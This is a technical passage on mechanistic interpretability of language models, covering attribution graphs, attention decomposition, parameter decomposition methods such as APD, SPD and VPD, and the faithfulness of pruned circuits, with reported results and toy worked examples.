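Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by restricting the features to a narrow domain. They ran the 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. In Haiku, most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 and features for adding numbers that end in 7 and 8 both feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5. These connections hold across the whole task, which a graph for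 one prompt can't show. But the researchers found them only after removing almost all the features that could interfere.

Specific features also make it harder to give a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Every specialised version of a feature needs its own connections, so the total number of edges can rise while each graph stays small.

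### Why the model attends where it does

Freezing the attention patterns removes part of the computation from the graph. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the answer comes from the earlier token "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model picked that token out of all the others.

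Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking down the attention score. Before the final normalisation, the score is a product of two vectors, one computed from the token that attends (the query) and one from the token it attends to (the key). If each token's residual stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

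score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of features at the two tokens, v_i and v_j are their directions, and W_QK is a fixed matrix for each head. An edge now starts from a pair of features, so with 100 active features at each token, every head has 10,000 such terms for a single pair of tokens.

In the example, the largest terms involve features on "Sally" that mark it as a name, and in particular an aunt's or uncle's. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of the relevant heads (about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads). Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When the prompt was about "Aunt Mary Sue", at least two pairs of features contributed independently, and Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification. The experiments show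 that some of the largest terms matter, but they don't show that the thousands of smaller ones can be ignored.

With this approach, the number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, which makes it hard to tell which heads an edge depends on. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. But edges that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they lack the fixed weights that made transcoders attractive.

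Others look for a small number of directions in the attention computation. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that the model writes into tokens and that attention heads read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. It also measures how much of the attention score these components leave unexplained, a measurement needed to judge whether a short list of interactions is enough.

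Researchers outside Anthropic can also build attribution graphs, using the open software library *circuit-tracer*, for any model that has suitable transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

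### Influence and computation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which they also apply to their own graphs. An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced the next, but not the function that connects them, so one can't compute the model's output from the graph alone. They contrast it with a computational graph, which contains the operations needed to get from input to output.

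A node in an attribution graph can have only two inputs and still be hard to understand, because the edges may not show how it combines them. Suppose two features have activations a = 2 and b = 3, and each edge is the activation multiplied by the node's derivative with respect to it. A node that computes 3a + 2b then has two edges of size 6, and so does a node that computes ab, so the two graphs are identical on this input. But if a rises to 4, the first node computes 18 and the second computes 12.

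The objection applies only partly to graphs from transcoders. Each feature in the local replacement model adds up its inputs and applies a known threshold, so one could calculate the output from the prompt's tokens. But the calculation also needs error terms and attention patterns from the original model's run on the same prompt, so it is exact for that prompt and each new prompt requires a new run. The full replacement model can process new prompts without the original MLPs, but its answer differed from the original model's in half of the test cases.

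The graphs also leave out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, it matters that these features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph can look sparse partly because it omits connections to inactive features.

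Bushnaq and colleagues also object to replacing parts of a network with parts of a different form. A transcoder can represent computations that the narrower MLP cannot, so it may produce the right outputs in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could happen even if the outputs matched perfectly on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with their own method, which splits up the original weights, on Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model. They report that their method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy under standard training, and was less prone to dividing one general feature into many specific ones.

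## Can a network's weights be split into parts of which few are used at a time?

Parameter decomposition writes a network's original weights as a sum of simpler parts, rather than replacing an MLP with a transcoder. The aim is for the network to need only a few parts on any input. In the largest test so far, Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model needed about 205 of nearly 10,000 parts for each token, although its predictions got noticeably worse with only those. There is much less evidence about how the parts interact.

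### What counts as a part

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed this approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They note that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but needlessly long, and that many neurons have several functions. They instead look for simple parts that sum to the network's weights, most of which are unnecessary on any given input.

Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but together they form a single direction in the space of all weights. Removing this part of the weights should not change the output for inputs unrelated to the sky. Weights can have no effect on the output because the incoming activations have no component along the direction they read from, or because the neuron they feed is switched off.

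The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, called a parameter subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v and adds that multiple of u to the output. In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. W is therefore the sum of five rank-one pieces, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. When only the third feature is active, the network needs only the third piece. The SVD cannot find these five pieces, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions.

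Requiring the parts to sum to the weights also limits how finely one can divide a computation. Suppose a layer applies the same linear map to every input. A transcoder can become sparser by using more features, each for a narrower class of inputs, but under Braun and colleagues' criteria the best description is a single part that performs the whole map.

### From toy models to two sentences

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first method, trains a set of parts that are each as large as the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two other losses make the parts sum to the original weights and push each part towards low rank.

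On the toy model of superposition, APD found the directions of the columns of W almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best match was 0.998 with five features in two dimensions and 0.996 with 40 features in ten. But the recovered columns were only 89 and 94 per cent of the correct length. The smaller model was also brittle, and Braun and colleagues had to change how they calculated the attributions to get this result.

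A harder test used a network that computes y = x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD found a part for each function. Braun and colleagues then ablated half of the parts at a time. The error rose a lot when the ablated half included parts for the active inputs, and only a little otherwise. But some parts also partly computed a second function, and this was more common in a version of the network with the neurons divided between two layers.

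Researchers disagree about what this toy model computes. Computation in superposition depends on sparse inputs, because each neuron is then rarely needed for two computations at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network relied on sparse inputs less than expected, but they couldn't confirm this, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition. A later post gives a clearer answer in its title, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

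The architecture gives one reason to think so. The network embeds its inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and reads its outputs from the same directions, which overlap by about 0.03 on average. A little of each input therefore leaks into the other outputs. The MLP can reduce its error by cancelling some of this leakage, without computing any ReLUs. So the network may not be computing all 100 functions properly, even though it does better than one that computes 50 perfectly and ignores the rest. If it isn't, APD's parts still match the network's weights, but the experiment is weaker evidence that APD can separate computations that share neurons.

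APD was also impractical for larger models. In the worst case, the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, and it often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer. In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed local loss landscape decomposition as one way around these problems. Like APD, it looks for a set of directions in weight space, only a few of which each input needs, but it trains them to reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes it as a related method.

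The other was stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). SPD uses rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory than parts the size of the network. It trains a separate function to predict which subcomponents an input needs, and checks the predictions by ablating the others by random amounts. They tested SPD on toy models with known mechanisms, including those from the APD experiments.

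Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers, where a token's importance can depend on the tokens around it. For example, the second "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" probably matters more for what follows than the first. They therefore added a small attention layer to the function that predicts which subcomponents are needed.

Their first test was a two-layer transformer that sees a special token twice and has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the known solution, the first layer marks the token that came after the special one, and the second layer finds and copies it. SPD recovered this solution with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. Christensen and Smith think that this matrix needs more because it must distinguish 128 possible tokens. However, the attention patterns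 in the recovered first layer differed noticeably from the original ones.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The model needed 96 subcomponents for both sentences together, which they describe as a 99 per cent reduction in size. That figure overstates how much one can leave out, because an attention head without active subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the tokens. Suppressing two directions in the first MLP for Bryant, or one for Woods, made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport. But it could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. This is evidence of sparsity for two facts, but little evidence of how many parts GPT-2 needs for ordinary text.

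### Ablating parts in the worst combination

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq and colleagues worked with ordinary text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is based on SPD but tests much more strictly which subcomponents the network doesn't need.

The central quantity is a subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1 for each token. At 1, the network needs the subcomponent in full, while at 0, one should be able to ablate it partly or completely without affecting the output. A separate transformer predicts these values from the model's activations. To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

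m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.25, the mask can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. The masked weight matrix is the sum of m uvᵀ over its subcomponents, and the model should behave as before whatever the values of r. Any difference between the original matrix and the unmasked sum goes into a remainder called Δ, whose importance is fixed at zero.

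The training loss has five terms, each multiplied by its own coefficient:

- **Stochastic reconstruction** draws r at random and measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original ones. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.
- **Adversarial reconstruction** uses the same measure, but an optimiser chooses r to make the divergence as large as possible.
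- **Importance minimality** adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so this term gets closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.
- **Frequency minimality** multiplies each subcomponent's gᵖ by log₂(1 + n), where n is the sum of that subcomponent's gᵖ over the batch.
- **Remainder size** is the mean squared value of the entries of Δ.

The reconstruction terms use many different ablations because removing all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at once can be misleading. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

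Another, more general way to cheat is to invent a separate part to produce the right output for each training example, and mark only that part as important on that example. Each example would then need only one part, but the parts would form a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. VPD rules this out by leaving some of the unimportant parts switched on, since the parts for other examples would then make the output wrong.

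The frequency term discourages solutions in which one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs. If such a subcomponent is fully important on four tokens, it contributes 4 to the importance term and 4 × log₂5, or about 9.3, to the frequency term. If two subcomponents are each fully important on two of those tokens instead, their total contribution to the importance term is still 4, but their contribution to the frequency term falls to about 6.3. Bushnaq and colleagues added this term after seeing subcomponents whose role depended on whether their activation was positive or negative.

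### What a small language model needs

Bushnaq and colleagues trained Goodfire's four-layer model, which has 28 million parameters outside the embeddings, on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were still in use, with an average importance above one in a million.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per token | Share needed |
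|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The matrices have up to 768 singular directions each, or 18,432 in total, so 205 is also small compared with the number an SVD would use. The subcomponents in use can cover at most 9,972 of these directions. If the matrices have full rank, nearly half of their directions lie in pieces that the method treats as almost never necessary. These pieces resemble the free directions that motivated the local interaction basis, but they are free only if the model works without them.

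How well it works depends on what one leaves switched on:

| Active subcomponents | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

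The last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it had the same loss. This measure is very sensitive towards the end of training, when the loss falls slowly, so a loss only 0.01 higher corresponds to 18 per cent less training compute.

The figure of 205 subcomponents corresponds to the row for importance above 0. The loss in that row is 0.23 higher than in the original model, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about a fifth lower. Random masks give a better result, but they leave a completely unimportant subcomponent half active on average, so that result doesn't come from a model with only 205 subcomponents per token.

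Recovering 8 to 27 per cent of the compute is not bad by the standards of the field. The only other published figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10 per cent, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, whereas they masked the whole model. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. They also say they could easily have reached a nearly perfect loss with only the important subcomponents by training for that directly, but the result might not have reflected the model's own computation.

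The stricter test is to choose the worst masks. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same masks across a batch of 128 sequences and let an optimiser adjust them for different numbers of steps:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though the optimiser can only weaken subcomponents that are supposed to be partly or wholly unnecessary.

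This is a problem for combining explanations of different inputs. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one sentence, and another set explains its output on a second. If unimportant subcomponents really make no difference, the two sets together should work for both sentences, and one could keep adding sentences until the explanation covered the whole model. But if some combinations of unimportant subcomponents can wreck the output, combining the sets may fail.

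Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to survive every possible ablation. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add a little noise. Suppose 100 of them each add or subtract 0.01. The total would typically be about 0.1 in size, but an optimiser could raise it to about 0.5 by removing only the negative contributions. They share the masks across a batch to make noise on individual inputs hard to exploit, which also makes such noise a less convincing explanation for the collapse at 160 steps. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs.

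Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether they could change one subcomponent without disturbing the rest. They picked one that is active where the model predicts emoticons and altered it to promote the letter "o". The edit had some effects elsewhere and worked less well than a standard fine-tuning method. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour that seemed to involve only a few subcomponents.

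### Are these parts better than transcoder features?

Bushnaq and colleagues report the better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy when they replaced all four MLPs at once. It held whether the transcoders wrote to one layer or several, and whether they counted active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, or total active parameters.

But VPD learns to reproduce the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to reproduce the final predictions too. Some received the original model's activations in every layer, and others received activations that contained the errors of transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows how much each method raised the loss. The transcoders in it have one dictionary per layer.

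| Method | Tested as trained | Tested with the other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained for, although VPD still does about equally well in both tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors, so they no longer imitated the individual MLPs. However, VPD's training masks random subsets of the weight matrices, which exposes it to both kinds of input. Transcoders trained on a similar mixture might also be more stable, so the experiment doesn't establish that VPD is more stable because it splits the weights.

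VPD has a clearer advantage in the number of units it uses. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each time, 6,500 to 7,000 of them were active at least once per million tokens, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features per dictionary, 57 per cent of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. In the smallest VPD decomposition, 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents had more than one close match in the largest. This matters for sparsity over all inputs because if the number of units stops growing, so does the number of possible connections between them.

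But the units found in different runs match only partly. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the random seed, the directions that VPD subcomponents read from and write to had average best-match similarities of 0.52 and 0.48. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13. Ordinary transcoders scored higher, at 0.81 with one dictionary per layer and 0.61 with cross-layer dictionaries, but those trained on the final predictions scored only 0.44 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the number of parts could be a property of the network even though the parts themselves and their interactions depend on the run.

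### Few parts, but how many interactions?

None of VPD's five loss terms penalises interactions between subcomponents. With 205 subcomponents at a token, there are about 21,000 possible pairs, and the training loss doesn't depend on how many of them interact. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs for particular behaviours, but they first prune the subcomponents to those the behaviour needs, so the graphs don't show how many of the possible pairs interact.

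Attention gives the most concrete picture of the possible interactions. As with features, one head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs, here of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ_c Σ_d (x · v_c) (u_c · R u_d) (v_d · y)

where x and y are the activations at the attending token and the token it attends to, c runs over query subcomponents and d over key subcomponents. The matrix R depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the middle factor is a fixed connection strength for each distance. In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, which makes 720 pairs. This is a short enough list to inspect, and it covers all inputs.

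One of these pairs makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens, and removing its contribution destroys much of that attention in all of them. Its two subcomponents are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, so some parts are used on nearly every token. Another pair detects phrases like "it is" by combining a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" with a key subcomponent for "it".

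MLPs are harder to describe because several subcomponents can feed the same neuron. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −3. The first alone would make the neuron output 2, but together they make it output 0, so the effect of one depends on the other. This interaction is between two parts of the same layer, unlike the edges in earlier sections.

In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how much of this goes on. For subcomponents c and d of an MLP's first weight matrix, they calculate

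I_cd = (Σ |u_c| |u_d| / Σ u_c²) × (Σ |a_c| |a_d| / Σ a_c²)

The first bracket sums over neurons and measures whether the two subcomponents write to the same neurons. The second sums over tokens and measures whether the two subcomponents are strongly active on the same tokens. Here a is a subcomponent's activation weighted by its importance. A subcomponent's interaction with itself is always 1.

Suppose c writes to one neuron, and d writes to that neuron and another, all with weight 1. If c has activation 2 on ten tokens, and d has activation 1 on only five of these, then I_cd is 1 × 10/40, or 0.25, and I_dc is ½ × 10/5, or 1. The measure is asymmetric because c has more influence than d on the neuron they share.

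In the first layer, most entries were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones either linked subcomponents that a clustering algorithm had put in the same larger component or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The other layers had a broadly similar pattern, but the second layer had particularly many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". The short list of attention pairs comes from the same layer, so it also warrants some caution.

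Bushnaq and colleagues expect training to discourage interactions between unrelated circuits. A circuit that looks up the location of the Eiffel Tower would give wrong answers if a circuit for adding months kept changing the first circuit's neurons. They also speculate that VPD may favour simple interactions indirectly, because it is hard to ablate many subcomponents safely if they all affect each other. They find the matrices encouraging but "far from definitive evidence", and note that the measure doesn't show how much any interaction affects the model's output.

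Some of the sparsity in these matrices may also come from the measure itself. Suppose two subcomponents write to exactly the same neurons, and each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently and with the same strength. Both are active on only 1 token in 10,000, so their entry is 0.01, even though they interact fully on those tokens. Small entries could therefore reflect how rarely the model uses each subcomponent. The blocks are similarly affected, because the clustering algorithm groups subcomponents that are important on the same tokens, which tends to make their entries large. To separate how strongly subcomponents interact from how often they are active together, one could calculate each pair's entry using only tokens where both are important, and compare the result with pairs whose output weights have been shuffled across neurons.

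## Is a small circuit that reproduces the answer the whole computation?

A circuit can give the right answer and still leave out most of what the model does to reach it. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned VPD's subcomponents for single predictions, six were enough for Goodfire's small language model to continue "The princess lost" with "her". When the prediction also had to hold under worst-case changes to the rest of the model, the pruning kept 150. Other researchers have found very different circuits for one task in the same network. A small circuit is therefore good evidence that a few parts can produce an answer, but weak evidence that the model uses only those parts.

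### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. VPD classifies about 205 subcomponents per token as necessary, or roughly 600 over these three words, but many of them matter only for other predictions. To find the ones that matter for "her", Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this prompt alone. The loss rewarded a high probability of "her" and penalised every subcomponent that stayed important.

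This search was run in two versions, lenient and strict. The lenient search switches unimportant subcomponents off. The strict search, like VPD's training, lets them have any strength between zero and full. Half of its reconstruction loss uses random strengths. For the other half, an optimiser called the adversary takes four steps to find strengths that make "her" as unlikely as possible.

The table shows the probability of the right word in each test. The last row is for "The prince lost his crown".

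| Word and search | Subcomponents kept | Original model | Others off | Others at random strength | Others set by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", lenient | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", strict | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", strict | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Random strengths alone don't expose the problem. A search that used only random strengths, with no adversary, kept 14 subcomponents for the princess prompt, but the adversary could still push the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

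Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Together, the six match the strongest routes in the larger graph almost exactly, and they still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing just one of them from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".

The lenient search also found six subcomponents for the prince prompt. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests it treats the male pronoun as the default. So a small graph can show something true about a model even if it is far from complete.

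A third prompt gave a similar gap. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. The lenient search kept 14 subcomponents and the strict search kept 158. The smaller graph again predicted the right token with all other subcomponents off but failed completely against the adversary.

The exact sizes depend on how heavily each search penalises importance. For the princess prompt, the penalty was about 11 times as large in the lenient search as in the strict one, which must account for some of the difference between 6 and 150. For the bracket, the penalty was only twice as large, and the strict graph still had 11 times as many subcomponents, so the adversary is probably the main reason for the gap.

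### What the small graph leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents make "her" likely but do not suppress the pathways that would predict other words. This does not matter when everything else is off, but it does once some of those pathways are back on.

Suppose a model chooses between "her" and "the" by giving each a score and converting the scores to probabilities. Part A adds 3 to the score of "her", part B adds 4 to the score of "the", and part C subtracts 2 from the score of "the".

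| Active parts | Score of "her" | Score of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full model) | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 3 | −2 | 0.99 |

A alone gives the right answer more confidently than the full model does. But if the explanation contains only A, an adversary can switch on B without C and reverse the answer. If it contains A and C, the worst the adversary can do is switch on B, which restores the original model.

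The pruned graphs behave similarly. The six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests they lack something the full model has. The 150 subcomponents give it a still higher probability when everything else is turned off, as one would expect if they include the suppressors but not everything the suppressors act on.

The example also shows a limit of the strict search. The full model gives "her" only 0.73 because of B, yet a graph of A and C passes the test without B. Bushnaq and colleagues asked only for a high probability of one word, so even the larger graph may not explain why the model was this uncertain. They note that the larger graph still misses some of the relevant computation, since it gets 0.443 under the adversary.

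### Explanations that add up

VPD demands robustness partly so that explanations of single inputs can be combined. The lookup table described in the previous section, which has one invented part for each input, shows what goes wrong without it. Take a layer that doubles its input, so its only weight is 2. For two training inputs, one could split this weight into three parts:

- a weight of 2, important only on the first input;
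- a weight of 2, important only on the second input;
- a weight of −2, never important.

The parts sum to the original weight, and each input needs only one of them. But when both important parts are active, the layer multiplies by 4 and gives the wrong output for both inputs. An adversary reveals the error on the first input by also switching on the part for the second. The correct description, a single part with a weight of 2 that is important on both inputs, passes the test.

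The strict graphs for the two royal prompts share 95 subcomponents at the same word positions, including those that respond to "lost", so the second prompt adds 65 to the first graph's 150. This overlap is encouraging, but the prompts differ by only one noun and its pronoun, so it is weak evidence of how fast the total would grow over ordinary text.

Circuits from other methods often fail on even slightly different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided standard tasks into variants, found a circuit for each and tested it on the others. The circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs. The paper concludes that a model can use different mechanisms for what people regard as one task. Some of the circuits may also have left out parts that matter only when the wording changes, as the six subcomponents left out the suppressors.

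### Can the test be too strict?

A strong enough adversary would also reject good explanations, because it can exploit the noise from inactive circuits in superposition. VPD's training limits this by sharing strengths across inputs, which pruning can't do because it works with a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the subcomponents that VPD had marked as important somewhere in that prompt. The other subcomponents get random strengths.

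That still leaves several hundred strengths to adjust. The adversary can also separate two subcomponents of one mechanism, which is a harsher test than removing the whole mechanism. Both problems could make the strict graphs too large. But the adversary takes only four steps, and the strict search trains against an equally limited one. A longer attack might lower the 0.443 and show that even 150 subcomponents are too few.

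Bushnaq and colleagues suggest deciding which ablations people would realistically want to make, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, and requiring a decomposition to remain valid under those ablations. They also argue that inactive circuits slightly affect the output. On this view, a description that omits them is mostly faithful, and its brevity is usually worth the small loss of accuracy. This seems reasonable, but it means the number of parts counted as necessary for a prediction depends on what the explanation is for.

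Some evidence from the bracket prompt doesn't depend on an adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the strict graph's second-layer attention output subcomponents at the position of "v" from the original model, and the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the graph itself, with everything outside it turned off, the probability stayed close to 1. With the adversary, it fell to 0.021. The lenient test therefore missed a dependence that ordinary ablation of the full model reveals, so ignoring harmless noise can't be the only reason its graphs are small.

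But a part can be necessary without being specific to brackets. Removing all but one of the attention output subcomponents in the last layer lowered the probability only to 0.498, while removing the remaining one destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think that this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations. A full account of the computation has to include it, although it explains little about how the model remembers an open bracket. Some of the 158 subcomponents may also be necessary without being specific to this task.

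### What other tests can show

Most circuit studies test only one way of disabling the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in designing such a test. They include whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace the ablated values with, and whether to ablate at every token. Each of the seven earlier studies they compared used a different combination.

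Much of this research uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". A well-known circuit for this task in GPT-2 is a list of edges, but its discoverers tested it by ablating whole nodes. Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating edges and varied other details of the test. They found that scores for this and other published circuits were highly sensitive to such changes, and concluded that a score partly reflects the researchers' method.

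With mean ablation, a suppressor that is equally active on all prompts keeps working even if it isn't in the circuit. The circuit is then less likely to fail for lack of suppression, but it omits part of the computation it relies on. Setting all activations outside the circuit to zero removes the suppressor too.

A circuit with missing parts can also get a good faithfulness score. For the task with John and Mary, the usual faithfulness score is the difference between the circuit's scores for the two names, as a percentage of the full model's difference. In the example with parts A, B and C, the full model's difference is 3 − 2 = 1 and the difference for A alone is 3, so A's faithfulness would be 300 per cent. Averaging this with poor results on other prompts could give a score near 100 per cent.

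Another approach is to compare a circuit with random ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three requirements into statistical tests: a circuit should perform about as well as the model, contain everything critical to the task, and be as small as possible. For instance, one can assume that a circuit is less faithful than 90 per cent of random circuits and check whether the data rule this out.

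*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from language models of several sizes. Each circuit performed better than all of 100 random subgraphs with the same number of edges. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 per cent in the other six. Together, these results make it clear that the search did not find these circuits by chance.

However, the six subcomponents for "her" would probably also do well in a comparison with random circuits. They reproduce the answer, removing just one of them changes it, and a random six would be unlikely to match them. Such a comparison can show that a circuit matters, but not that nothing else does.

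Removing a circuit can harm its task even if the circuit isn't specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five models, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were fairly consistent from one example to the next. But removing one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples.

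It would also help to run the same searches on networks with random weights, because a search that can choose among thousands of edges might assemble a working circuit that training never produced. There seems to be no published test of this for circuits in language models, but *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran one for features. It repeated its search for interpretable features in untrained versions of three models. Out of 175 candidates, it found none in two of the models and 11 in the third. This is reassuring about the features, but it doesn't show how often a search over edges would succeed by chance.

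### Many circuits for one answer

In a very small network, one can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

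Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ by only an edge or two, so the count overstates the number of separate mechanisms. But Méloux and colleagues also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network's activations. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so the usual criteria couldn't even determine which algorithm the network used.

It is unclear whether larger networks would have this problem to the same degree. The number of explanations grew quickly with the number of neurons, but fell as Méloux and colleagues trained the network on more logic gates at once, up to four. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. A language model is much larger still, which would suggest more explanations, but it also performs far more tasks, which would suggest fewer.

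Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit in GPT-2 for the task with John and Mary, then repeated the search with a penalty on reusing its edges. The two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The same method found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap for eight other tasks.

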